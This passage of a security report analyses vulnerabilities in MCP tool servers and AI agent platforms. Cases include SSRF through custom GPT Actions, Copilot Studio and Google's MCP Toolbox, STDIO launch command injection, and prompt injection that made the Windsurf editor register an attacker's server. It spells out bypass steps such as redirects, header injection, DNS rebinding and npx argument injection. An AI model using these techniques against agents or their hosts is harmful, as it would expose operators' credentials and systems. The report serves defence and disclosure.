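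Cyata does not give Anthropic's reasons for the first decision. The most likely reason is that the June report showed private files reaching the model but not an attacker. The decision was still poor, because the report already contained two of the three flaws that later received CVE numbers, including a security setting that had no effect. Operators who used the setting believed it confined the agent to one repository, but it did not, whether or not a file-writing tool ran beside the Git server.

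Anthropic removed the repository-creation tool in version 2025.9.25, on the grounds that the server should work only with existing repositories. The other fixes arrived in version 2025.12.18. To enforce the folder limit, the server now resolves any links in both paths before comparing them. The CVE numbers for all three flaws appeared on 17 December, 176 days after the first report. An operator who relied on CVE alerts would have had no warning about the repository-creation tool until almost three months after its removal. TechRadar reported in January 2026 that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

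The December version did not fix every path problem in the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (February 2026) describes a flaw in the staging tool, which accepted file paths outside the repository. An attacker could have the agent stage a private file, which a later commit and push could then send to another server. Version 2026.1.14 fixes the flaw, so operators who stopped at 2025.12.18 need to upgrade again.

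The Model Context Protocol's security policy describes the servers in this collection as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and offers no bounties for flaws in them. Anthropic might therefore answer that nobody should have relied on this server. Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, drew the opposite conclusion from its status as an example, calling it "the one developers are expected to copy" in comments to The Hacker News. Tal has the better argument, because upgrading the server doesn't repair code that developers copied from it, so a flaw in an example can outlast its fix. An audit of 10,121 tool servers, covered later, gives some idea of how common such flaws are.

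### One flaw, three severity levels

Advisories rate flaws from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which was also used to score the Semantic Kernel flaws at 10. For the Git server, GitLab's advisories use CVSS version 3.1 and GitHub's use version 4.0. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has since added version 3.1 ratings. *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), a page from the vulnerability-monitoring company Intruder, shows them next to GitHub's.

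| Flaw | GitHub, version 4.0 | GitLab, version 3.1 | NVD, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories created anywhere (CVE-2025-68143) | 6.5, medium | 8.8, high | 8.8, high |
| Argument injection (CVE-2025-68144) | 6.3, medium | 7.1, high | 7.1, high |
| Folder limit not enforced (CVE-2025-68145) | 6.4, medium | 8.1, high | 9.1, critical |

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reports that Cyata attributes the gap to version 4.0's more granular method. That is true, but the detailed ratings point to a more specific cause. Version 4.0 rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to "subsequent" systems beyond it. For the repository-creation flaw, NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* records that GitHub entered no harm to the vulnerable system and high harm to subsequent ones. GitLab's version 3.1 rating has no such split and counts the harm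 in full against the vulnerable component.

The score depends heavily on which system is harmed. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the non-profit that maintains the system, gives an example in which a user with an ordinary account on a machine obtains the administrator's password. This attacker needs more access than an attacker on the Git server did, yet the example scores 8.5 because all the harm falls on the vulnerable system.

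GitHub's choice is debatable. In another of FIRST's examples, a flaw in a PDF reader lets an attacker compromise other files on the same computer. FIRST counts no harm to a subsequent system there, because the reader has no access rules of its own. Without its folder setting, the Git server is much like that PDF reader. With the setting, it is more like the web application in a different example, which should stay within its own folders. FIRST counts harm outside those folders as harm to a subsequent system. GitHub's approach therefore suits the folder-limit flaw better than the repository-creation flaw, though neither score contains an arithmetic error.

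The folder-limit flaw also received two different scores under version 3.1. The ratings differ only in whether a user has to take part in the attack, which GitLab assumed and NVD did not. Either assumption is defensible for an agent. Someone usually asks the agent to read the page that contains the injected text, but an agent that processes tickets automatically may not need anyone to ask.

None of these scores reflects whether a file-writing tool runs beside the Git server, although that determines whether an attacker can run commands. FIRST says that the base score, the one advisories publish, measures severity, not risk, and leaves out the environment in which the software runs. It also tells analysts to limit the score to outcomes they are confident the attacker can reach. Its guidance on chained attacks lets analysts combine the ratings of several vulnerabilities, taking the easiest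 route in from one and the worst harm from another. But the Filesystem server only wrote a file in a folder where it had permission to write, which isn't a vulnerability and so has no score to combine.

FIRST's advice on scoring software libraries would suit tool servers better. Analysts can't know which programs will use a library, so they should assume a reasonable worst case and state that assumption. For the Git server, the worst case would have included a tool that writes files, since most setups had one. An advisory could have said so, and operators without such a tool could have lowered the rating. As things are, operators have to account for other tools entirely by themselves. If an operator adds a file-writing tool to an agent that still has an old version of the Git server, an attacker who could previously only read and destroy files can now run commands, but the published score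 stays at 6.5.

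## Web-request tools that reached internal systems: custom GPTs, Copilot Studio and Google's MCP Toolbox

A severity score leaves out where a tool runs, which matters more than almost anything else for a tool that fetches web addresses. Even if the tool only sends a request and returns the reply, it does so from a machine that can usually reach systems an outsider can't. In *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chose.

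### The same request from a laptop and from a cloud

The retailer's fetch server may be able to get a cloud token from the metadata service because it runs on a cloud machine. The same request from a home laptop normally fails, even though the tool's code and the address are identical.

Other internal addresses work similarly. Some ranges of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network, are reserved for private networks. The retailer's article database might have a private address that the fetch server can reach directly but that doesn't work from the public internet. The loopback address always refers to the machine that sent the request. Systems at such addresses often have weak authentication or none, because their developers assumed that only trusted programs could connect.

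A developer's laptop isn't always safe, though, because it may run services that trust anything on the same machine, as AutoGen Studio did, or be connected to an employer's network. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* warns that one mishandled address in a tool server can lead to remote code execution on a developer's laptop, as well as a foothold in a cloud account.

Cloud providers built the metadata service so that programs on a cloud machine could get credentials for storage, databases and other services without keeping keys in files, where they tend to leak. The operator gives the machine an identity with certain permissions, and programs on the machine request temporary tokens for it. Azure's version also provides the machine's name, IP address and operating system, according to CyberCX, a security company. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, by senyuuri, explains that the service is a target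 because it provides live credentials along with these harmless facts, and that the pattern is much the same on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

The service accepts a request largely because it comes from the right machine. Azure also requires the request to include a particular header, a named field sent with it. In the simplest form of SSRF, the attacker controls only the address, so the request lacks the header and fails. This safeguard doesn't work if the tool also lets the attacker set headers.

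### How custom GPTs exposed a cloud token

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has tailored for a specific purpose. Its builder can add Actions, which let it call outside services, such as a weather service, at addresses the builder enters. OpenAI's servers send these requests. Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, noticed this while building a custom GPT. In November 2025, he disclosed that he had used Actions to reach the metadata service of the underlying Azure machines.

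*ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* (Underhill, 2025) describes two safeguards that initially stopped Krut. OpenAI required every address to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, but Azure's metadata service uses unencrypted HTTP. Krut entered an HTTPS address that returned a redirect, a reply that sends the client to another address. OpenAI's server followed the redirect to the metadata service because the HTTPS rule applied only to the address Krut typed.

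Azure then refused the request because it lacked a required header. But Actions also let builders set a header for an outside service's API key, and OpenAI didn't restrict the header's name or value. Krut used this setting to supply the header Azure required. The metadata service then returned an OAuth token for Azure's management interface, which customers use to list and control their cloud resources.

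Both safeguards worked as written, but neither restricted where a request could end up. The HTTPS rule required encryption, and it blocked requests to the metadata service only because that service happened to use HTTP. Azure's rule worked only if someone who could misdirect a request couldn't also choose its headers, but a feature for logging in to outside services let them do so.

Krut was the builder, and a "Test" button in the interface sent the requests, so he didn't need prompt injection.

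OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly patched it, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*. How much damage an attacker could have done is less clear, because a token carries only the permissions of the machine's identity and neither article names a resource that this token gave access to. Underhill calls the token privileged but also reports that Krut had found worse flaws elsewhere.

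### The earlier case in Copilot Studio

Researchers at the security company Tenable had already gone further with such a token in 2024. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets customers build conversational assistants that send a web request with custom headers when a user says a certain phrase. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* reports that Microsoft blocked direct requests to the metadata service, including those that wrote its address as a single decimal number or used a domain name that pointed to it. However, a redirect from the researchers' own server got through. They had recently used the same bypass against three other Microsoft services.

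Azure's metadata service also rejects requests with a header showing that another server forwarded them. Copilot Studio added this header automatically, but its editor allowed line breaks inside header values. The researchers used these line breaks to stop the metadata service from recognizing the forwarding header as a header.

The researchers used the resulting token to get the master keys to an internal database. The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's own infrastructure, so they sent their requests through Copilot Studio and gained read and write access. The network restriction and the metadata service's trust in local requests both failed because the requests did come from inside Microsoft's infrastructure.

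Customers shared this infrastructure, although Tenable found no other customer's data immediately accessible. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2024-38206, as critical and quickly began addressing it. Because Microsoft runs the service, customers had no software to update.

### Mohiuddin's prediction and the five fixes

In May 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued that SSRF in MCP servers was a structural problem, and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would therefore all produce it. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organisations have since fixed flaws Mohiuddin reported: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. In October, Mohiuddin wrote that his May argument "stopped being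 a guess" when he saw the mistake recur.

Google's case has the best public documentation. MCP Toolbox for Databases is an open-source tool server that gives agents access to databases and includes a general tool for web requests. The operator configures the service that this tool contacts, and a tool call can supply part of the path, the portion of a web address after the site's name. This is safer than letting the model supply the whole address, but NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) explains that a crafted path could still change the destination. For instance, it could trigger an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the request specifies. The Toolbox cleaned up the input but then followed redirects without checking the IP address they led to.

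Google had recently added a fix to stop paths from escaping the part of a site the operator had chosen, according to the release notes in *github googleapis/mcp-toolbox v1.3.0* (2026), dated 21 May. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 were still vulnerable, because a path within the permitted part of a site can lead to a page that redirects elsewhere.

The flaw affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. IONIX's *CVE-2026-14540* dates the fixed version, 1.5.0, to 18 June. It checks IP addresses and lets operators set permitted and blocked ranges. MITRE's CVE entry, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), appeared six weeks after that release and credits Mohiuddin.

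Google scored the flaw 8.0 (high) under CVSS version 4.0. The score was already reduced because nobody had reported exploitation. Google counted all the harm against the Toolbox and none against other systems, which is odd because the flaw's main danger is access to other systems. NIST later entered a version 3.1 rating, recorded in AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-14540 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026), which assumes less harm and that an attack requires a user to take part. That rating works out to 6.1 (medium).

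There is little evidence of attacks. On 31 July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) lists an estimated probability of exploitation below 1 per cent. IONIX says it is tracking "ongoing exploitation attempts", but it describes none, and the phrase appears in a notice promoting its scanning service.

The JPMorgan flaw was in an open-source tool server for searching documentation. By Mohiuddin's account, two of its tools fetched content. One checked the address's domain against a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. An attacker who could influence the agent's tool calls could use the unchecked tool, so the list gave no protection against SSRF. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller. JPMorgan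 confirmed the finding and deployed a fix, and Mohiuddin describes the severity as medium.

Corgea's *@utcp/http* describes a similar gap in a library for calling tools over the web. The library checked an address when a developer registered a set of tools, but not when an agent called one. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking tool description at a permitted address and have it direct calls to an internal address. In both cases, the developers knew that addresses could be dangerous but put the check in one operation instead of in the code that sends every request.

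Weaviate's fix restricts its Google module's address settings to Google's own API hosts. DINUM's flaw was in its official server for France's open-data platform. The server fetched addresses supplied from outside. Tangerang fixed the same type of flaw.

Mohiuddin also said that five US federal MCP servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still had open findings when Stanciuc's article appeared on 6 October 2026. There appears to be no later public account of fixes or an agency response. An open finding is a researcher's report that the owner has not resolved, so it doesn't establish that an attacker could get anything valuable from those servers.

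### Why checking the text of an address is not enough

To fetch a page, a program first reads the site's name from the URL. It looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and IP addresses, and connects to the IP address it receives. If the server responds with a redirect, the program repeats the process with the new URL. A check on the text of the original URL covers only the first step.

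An IP address can be written in several valid ways, including the decimal form that Tenable tried and forms that embed an IPv4 address in an IPv6 address, so a filter that looks for only one misses the others. Some tools don't check for internal addresses at all. CraftedSignal's *Server-Side Request Forgery in mcp-webresearch (CVE-2026-65056)* (2026) describes a vulnerability, with a severity score of 8.2, in a research tool that checked an address's protocol but accepted private IP addresses. A prompt injection could therefore bring internal pages and credentials into the model's context.

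Looking up the name before approving the request is better, but the address can change before the tool connects. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the attacker owns a domain and runs its DNS server. The server returns a public IP address when the tool checks the domain, so the tool approves the request. When the tool looks up the name again to connect, the server returns a private address. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, explains this attack and also warns about redirects.

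A redirect creates the same kind of gap between the address a tool checks and the address it requests. The Python version of the library that Corgea describes rejected internal addresses in the original request, but its underlying web client followed redirects without repeating the check. SecureLayer7 (2026) reports that version 1.1.4 turns off automatic redirects, checks each new address and stops after five redirects.

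### What a correct check does

Syed's draft requires the tool to check the resolved IP address at the moment of connection, and again for every redirect. Rhumb, in *MCP Fetch SSRF Protection Checklist*, gives a similar sequence. For the support agent's fetch tool, a correct check would work like this:

1. Parse the address and accept only the web protocols the tool needs.
2. Look up the site's name and collect every IP address it leads to.
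3. Refuse the request if any of them is private, loopback or link-local (the range that contains the usual metadata address), including equivalents in the newer IPv6 format.
4. Connect to an IP address that has just passed, without looking up the name again. The tool still has to use the original name when it verifies the site's certificate.
5. If the reply is a redirect, either stop or return to the first step with the new address.

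The order matters because the fourth step closes the gap that DNS rebinding exploits, and the fifth would have stopped the redirects in the custom GPT, Copilot Studio and Toolbox cases. An operator who needs the tool to reach one internal service can permit that service alone. The framework for building MCP servers documented in docs.rs' *rmcp-server-kit 1.3.2* sensibly blocks the metadata address even when the operator allows private addresses.

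The retailer could restrict the support agent further by permitting only the domains of the few couriers whose tracking pages it needs. The best option is for the model to supply a courier's name and a parcel number and for the tool to build the URL. The tool would still need to check redirects, because Google's flaw arose in a design where the operator had already chosen the site.

Blocking internal addresses does not stop a tool from sending credentials to an outside address. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) describes another flaw in Google's Toolbox, with a severity score of 8.4, that affects versions 0.19.1 to 1.4.0. One tool retrieved medical records page by page and accepted the address of the next page as an argument. It attached its access token to every request, whatever the destination, so an attacker could supply the address of a public server and collect the token. That server would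 pass every step in the list above. The tool should send its token only to the service that the token is for.

These checks are hard to write correctly. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December, describes an SSRF flaw in the two functions a fetch server used to validate addresses and the IP addresses they resolved to. The flaw scores 9.2 and is fixed in version 1.2.0. Most developers would do better to use a maintained library than to write their own checks.

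A tool that controls a full browser also looks up names itself and loads images and scripts from addresses in the page, so checking only the address in the tool call misses those requests. A network rule outside the browser (egress control) can cover them if every relevant program is behind it. ToolHive runs tool servers in isolated containers and includes a proxy for restricting their network access, but according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026), its own code for finding out how to log in to a remote server ran on the host, outside the containers. That code fetched addresses chosen by the remote server without checking for internal ones.

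### Do five cases show a structural fault?

Mohiuddin's five cases give his claim some support, but less than he suggests. He reported all five himself, and five successes are weak evidence without the number of servers he examined and found sound. The Google case may not confirm the prediction he made in May, because he may already have known about the flaw. Google released its fix on 18 June, so he must have found the flaw either before the prediction or within a few weeks after it. Google's records document its flaw, but the details of the JPMorgan and Weaviate cases come from Mohiuddin.

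Other findings fill part of this gap. Barnes (2026) reports in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* that a toolkit for the web framework Laravel fetched addresses from a chat request without validating them. Bishop Fox covers SSRF in tools from three more projects. CloudSEK, a security company, describes an unnamed customer whose audio-download tool accepted any address and formed part of a chain that exposed live Amazon credentials. BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers and flagged 36.7 per cent as potentially vulnerable, according to Forkast. It is very unlikely that Mohiuddin found the only careless teams.

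But some of these flags will be false alarms. CyberneticsPlus (2026), which also scans tool servers, withdrew a finding against a browser tool after the tool's maintainers replied that it was meant to open any address. Microsoft gave a similar answer about its document converter, MarkItDown. In Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*, a spokesperson says the reported scenario poses no significant risk to customers because it requires using the feature outside its intended design.

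Microsoft's answer is reasonable for someone converting a web page on a home computer, but much weaker if an operator runs the converter on a cloud machine and lets an agent choose the addresses. Microsoft rated the Copilot Studio flaw critical, and in that case it ran the machines and could see what a forged request would reach. The author of a downloadable tool doesn't know where it will run, so it is safer to block internal addresses by default and let operators allow them if needed.

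Even if the flaw is common, MCP may not be the cause. Copilot Studio's web requests and custom GPTs' Actions had the same weakness without MCP. SSRF has been on a widely used list of the top risks to web applications since 2021, as a security manager pointed out to SecurityWeek. Syed argues in a draft that MCP lacks binding security requirements. Such requirements would probably help, but the five cases don't show that MCP makes the flaw more common, because they don't compare MCP servers with other software that fetches addresses for users.

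MCP's shared code does seem to have caused one variant. Billieres, in *MCP Security Research*, found that when a malicious tool server supplied an address for login information, the official Python and TypeScript libraries would fetch it without checking where it led. Applications built on those libraries, including Claude Desktop and Claude Code, had the same flaw. But shared code can't explain Mohiuddin's cases if, as he says, the teams shared none.

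A more plausible explanation is that ordinary web clients follow redirects and connect to internal addresses unless a developer configures them not to. This default is convenient when a developer chooses the address, but in an agent the model may choose it after reading a stranger's ticket. The reply then enters the model's context, and another tool may send it elsewhere. Developers who assume the address comes from their own agent have little reason to change the default. The fault is structural in this sense, but not inevitable. The Amazon project that JPMorgan adapted avoided it by never fetching an address the caller supplied.

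## Starting a tool server runs a command: the dispute over MCP's STDIO launch

A local tool server can endanger its host before the agent calls any tool. Opening an STDIO connection starts the program named in a configuration entry, so anyone who can write that entry can run a program of their choice.

Starting an MCP tool server over STDIO runs a command. In April 2026, the security company OX Security called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. Anthropic called it expected behaviour. They agree about what the software does but disagree about who should prevent its misuse.

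### From a configuration entry to a running program

The retailer's entry for the support agent's ticket server might look like this:

`"tickets": {"command": "python", "args": ["ticket_server.py"]}`

The command is the program to start, and the arguments specify what it should do. Cantina reproduces the code in MCP's official Python library that passes both to the function that creates a process. The official TypeScript library works the same way. As longform.social explains, the command can be anything if the application doesn't filter it.

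To check whether the program is a tool server, the client has to start it and try to communicate with it. If the program isn't one, the connection fails and the client reports an error, but flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* points out that the program has already run by then. The error may therefore be a sign of a successful attack.

### What OX Security tested

OX's researchers looked for applications that let an outsider influence such an entry. They ran commands on six production platforms and reported problems to more than 30 projects and vendors.

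Many of the affected applications have a settings form where users add a tool server by entering the command that starts it. According to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, some of these forms passed the command to the server without requiring a login or checking the text.

Flowise, an application for building agents, accepted only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got past these checks in one step by using an option of `npx`, a program that downloads and runs JavaScript packages. This is argument injection, as in Anthropic's Git server. It worked because Flowise restricted which programs could start but not which options they could be given.

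The researchers also used prompt injection to make a code editor change its own configuration. They submitted a harmless test server to 11 registries, where users find tool servers to install, and nine accepted it.

OX's April announcement lists these flaws in agent frameworks and applications:

| Product | CVE number | Attacker's way in | Status in OX's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Settings form | Reported |
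| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Configuration text, with an account | Patched |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Settings form, no account | Reported |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Web interface, no account | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Settings form, with an account anyone can open | Patched |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Settings form, no account | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | Settings form, no account | Reported |
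| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Arguments to a permitted program | Warning |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Prompt injection | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Connection type altered in transit | Patched |

"Reported" means that OX had told the developers about the flaw but listed no patch. The list gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number, probably by mistake, so operators should also search by product name. The list may also be out of date, since AI Shield Daily (2026), an anonymous blog, reports that Windsurf fixed its flaw in versions after 1.9544.26.

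### Which figures OX measured

OX's headline figures are 7,000 public servers, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Only the first is a count of machines. According to flyingpenguin, OX found 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Flyingpenguin describes all of them as confirmed vulnerable, but OX makes the weaker claim in its announcement that they are "publicly accessible", and reports running commands on only six platforms.

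The figure of 200,000 is an extrapolation, about 27 times the number of servers OX found. OX did not explain the calculation in its announcement. VentureBeat's headline, *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, presents this upper estimate as a count.

The download figure is real, but it counts package downloads, not exposed applications. It appears to be the sum of 73 million downloads of MCP's Python library, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP, a toolkit for building tool servers. An automated build system may download the same package many times a day, and installing a package that depends on the MCP library can add to both packages' totals. More importantly, an application that contains the library is exposed only if an outsider can influence its configuration entries. Smimite similarly argues in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that OX's technical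 finding is narrower than its headline suggests.

The six platforms and the individual flaws are much better evidence than any of these totals. They show that several development teams independently let strangers choose the command, but not how many teams avoided the mistake, because OX's announcement doesn't include the number of applications it examined and found safe.

### Anthropic's reply

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. In the reply that flyingpenguin reproduces, Anthropic called the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and said it believed the design was "a secure default". According to OX, Anthropic also said that developers were responsible for sanitising the input. The argument is that STDIO exists to start a local program, so starting the program named in the entry can't be a flaw, and whoever builds an application must control what goes into the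 entry.

Most of this became public through OX. VentureBeat reports that "expected" was the only word Anthropic had explicitly put on the record, and that Anthropic didn't answer its request for comment.

The Model Context Protocol project takes the same position in its security policy, which lists attacks between a client and a server over STDIO among the intentional behaviours that don't count as vulnerabilities. But this only partly answers OX, because the policy concerns a malicious client or server. In the attacks through settings forms, the client isn't malicious, and a third party chooses what it starts.

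After OX's first report, Anthropic changed the guidance to recommend that developers use STDIO adapters "with caution", but it didn't change the code. In ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX's researchers responded that "developers are not security engineers" and can't all be expected to discover the danger themselves.

Other companies sided with Anthropic. LangChain assigned responsibility to application authors, and FastMCP's developers said they didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability. Google described it as a known issue in its Gemini command-line assistant, with no fix planned soon. flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a competing security product, takes this agreement as a sign of poor threat modelling. The agreement is weak evidence for either side, because siding with OX would have meant extra work for all of these companies.

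### Three deployments

Whether the launch is a vulnerability depends mostly on who can write the entry.

Anthropic is right about deployments on one person's desktop. Suppose a shop owner runs the support agent on her own laptop and types in the configuration entries herself. She can already start any program on the laptop, so STDIO gives her no new power. An attacker who can edit her configuration file can probably edit her terminal's start-up file too, with much the same result.

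If the shop owner copies an entry from one of the registries, she is installing a stranger's software, though pasting a line of text may not feel like it. OX's test shows that most registries wouldn't have protected her. But the launch itself works as she intended, and a malicious tool server would be just as dangerous if she had downloaded and started it by hand. The remedy is therefore to check what the registry distributes.

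**A shared web platform.** Suppose a company runs a website where customers build their own agents and can enter the command that starts a tool server. The command runs on the company's machine under the platform's account, so it may be able to read other customers' data and keys. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* explains that STDIO assumes one trusted caller and cannot detect when several users share a server. Penligent likewise attributes the danger to untrusted content reaching the function that starts a process.

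OX is right that this is a serious vulnerability, and most of the flaws it lists are of this kind. But the application's developer is best placed to fix it, as Anthropic argues, because the MCP library can't determine whether an administrator or a stranger wrote the text it receives. LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT all have patches, even though MCP's design hasn't changed.

But filtering the text is difficult, and Langflow, an open-source application for building agents and workflows, had problems similar to Flowise's. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, published on 31 July 2026, describes a flaw in how Langflow validated the command field of tool-server settings, which let anyone with an ordinary account run commands on the server. It also describes an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, and an incomplete filter for Docker options that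 let a user read or change files on the host. IBM fixed all of these in Langflow 1.11.0.

A platform can avoid the filtering problem by never accepting commands from customers. It can offer only tool servers that its own staff have configured, or let customers connect only to remote servers. The second option also requires a server-side check. DocsGPT's flaw let an attacker change the connection type while a request was in transit, so hiding the STDIO option on a web page isn't enough.

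In Windsurf, an AI code editor, malicious web content could make the assistant add the attacker's tool server to the configuration file. AI Shield Daily reports that this required no click and produced no confirmation prompt. The editor would then start the attacker's program. An assistant with a file-writing tool but no code interpreter could make the same configuration change.

OX also lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Google's assistant as vulnerable. It says that only Windsurf could be exploited without the user doing anything, but elsewhere in the same announcement it describes both Windsurf and Cursor as "zero-click". Cursor's developers replied that the user must accept any edit to the file. That defence is reasonable if the user sees and understands the full command, but people who approve dozens of edits a day may not read each one.

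Anthropic's principle that developers must control the input still applies here, but the developer is now the maker of the assistant, which includes Anthropic as the maker of Claude Code. Either the assistant should be unable to write to the file, or the editor should require the user's approval before starting anything new, because being on the user's own disk isn't enough to make the file trustworthy.

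One program can write the entry and another can use it. IBM's July bulletin includes CVE-2026-9077, which let a remote attacker with a Langflow account add tool servers to the configuration files of code editors on the same host. Langflow was supposed to accept such changes only from the local machine, but the attacker could bypass that restriction. An operator who checked only the editor would have missed the flaw, which was in Langflow.

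The retailer's support agent is less exposed than Windsurf if its configuration file is outside the attachments folder and the `agent` account can't change it. If the account can change it, a path traversal flaw in the ticket server might let a customer's attachment replace the file.

### Would a change to MCP have helped?

OX proposed four changes, including having MCP's libraries block high-risk programs by default, and Anthropic declined all of them. The main technical objection, as VentureBeat gives it, is that sanitising the launch would either break it or move the attack one layer down. Tool servers commonly start through general-purpose programs such as Python or `npx`. Blocking these programs would stop many legitimate servers, but permitting them would still let an attacker exploit their arguments. OX's own success against Flowise supports this objection.

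OX also suggested replacing free-form commands with manifests, files that describe in advance how to start each server. This would help a web platform whose staff write the manifests, but it would help much less if the attacker could write one, as the assistant in Windsurf could write a configuration entry. A further proposal would have registries require manifests signed by verified developers. This addresses the shop owner's problem, though a verified developer can still publish a harmful or carelessly written server.

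The remaining proposal, which is the most convincing, would require developers to set an explicit "dangerous mode" option before launching a server with arguments that can change. The library couldn't reliably detect where a value came from, and some developers would set the option without thinking. But a developer building a settings form would at least learn that the form runs commands, and an auditor could search the code for the option. The burden on everybody else would be small.

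OX goes too far in saying that a fix in the libraries would have protected millions of users instantly. Application developers would first have had to adopt the new version, and it would not have helped applications that start processes with their own code. Anthropic may also no longer have had the authority to decide alone. Tom's Hardware reports that the company had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX made contact.

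### Langflow: when the platform itself is reachable

OX's research in April found 915 Langflow servers on the public internet. According to flyingpenguin, an attacker could get a session on such a server without logging in and then take over the machine. Six months later, Langflow still hadn't fully blocked this attack.

IBM, which handles vulnerability reports for Langflow, published a bulletin on four new flaws on 28 October 2026 and updated it the next day. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that two of them score 9.8 out of 10 and can be exploited without an account. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code. They affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Version 1.13.0 fixes them, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, confirms that IBM offers no workaround.

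The authentication flaw comes from automatic login, a convenience feature. When it is enabled, Langflow treats every visitor as a superuser, an account with full control of the application, without asking for a password. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains how an attacker could combine the two flaws. The attacker requests a session from the automatic-login address, uses it to reach Langflow's MCP interface, and lists the tools there. Some of these tools can create workflows containing custom Python code, which Langflow then runs on the server.

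The last part of this account is partly Trent's inference. IBM's bulletin connects the code-execution flaw to the listing of MCP tools, but the public test module for the authentication flaw only lists the tools, without running anything. The bulletin also leaves unclear whether servers with automatic login turned off are vulnerable, so turning it off may not be a safe substitute for upgrading.

IBM had already tried to fix automatic login. In July, IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) described how anyone who could reach a server could get a superuser token valid for 365 days. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026), published the same day, described how an attacker could then submit Python code to a validation function, which ran parts of the code while checking it. IBM released version 1.10.1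 to fix both problems, but according to Trent, the fixes shortened the token's lifetime and still let anonymous visitors obtain a session.

Two weeks later, IBM's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026) reported a built-in superuser password that still worked even if the operator had set a different one. So an operator who had turned off automatic login could still have been exposed until version 1.10.2.

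Because of these flaws, the security of an agent built in Langflow hardly depends on which tools it has. A retailer could use Langflow to build an agent that only searches help articles, and an attacker could still take over the platform without sending the agent a message. OX's proposed restrictions on STDIO wouldn't necessarily have stopped the October attack, because a Langflow superuser can run Python without starting a tool server. Running custom code in Langflow and starting a program through STDIO are both legitimate features, and the damage comes from letting the wrong person use them.

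Langflow's history also gives some support to OX's argument about defaults. A description in Langflow's code warned that automatic login bypassed authentication and was only for development, yet the setting was on by default in version 1.12.8. An operator who never read the warning got the dangerous configuration. Version 1.13 turns the setting off. Anthropic's advice to use STDIO with caution likewise protects only people who read it.

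By early November, there were no public reports of attacks using the October flaws, but attackers already target Langflow. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists six other Langflow flaws as exploited, including the July code-execution flaw. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) describes attacks on yet another, CVE-2026-0768, which attackers can also exploit without an account.

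Langflow servers commonly hold keys for model providers, databases and other tools. Cornelißen advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to treat those keys as stolen and replace them. A company that hosts tool servers for many customers may hold thousands of such keys.

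## Containers and stored credentials: Smithery, a GitLab tool server and Salesloft Drift

Smithery, one of these companies, runs a registry of MCP tool servers and also hosts many of them, so that users can connect to a server without running it themselves. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, a security company that specialises in leaked credentials, found that anyone who submitted a tool server to Smithery could take control of the others without sending anything to an agent.

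### How one build setting exposed 3,243 applications

To have Smithery host a tool server, a developer gave it a GitHub repository containing the server's code. Smithery built the code into a Docker image, a package from which containers start. Docker builds an image by following a recipe file, which can use anything in a folder called the build context. The developer supplied both the recipe and the setting that named this folder.

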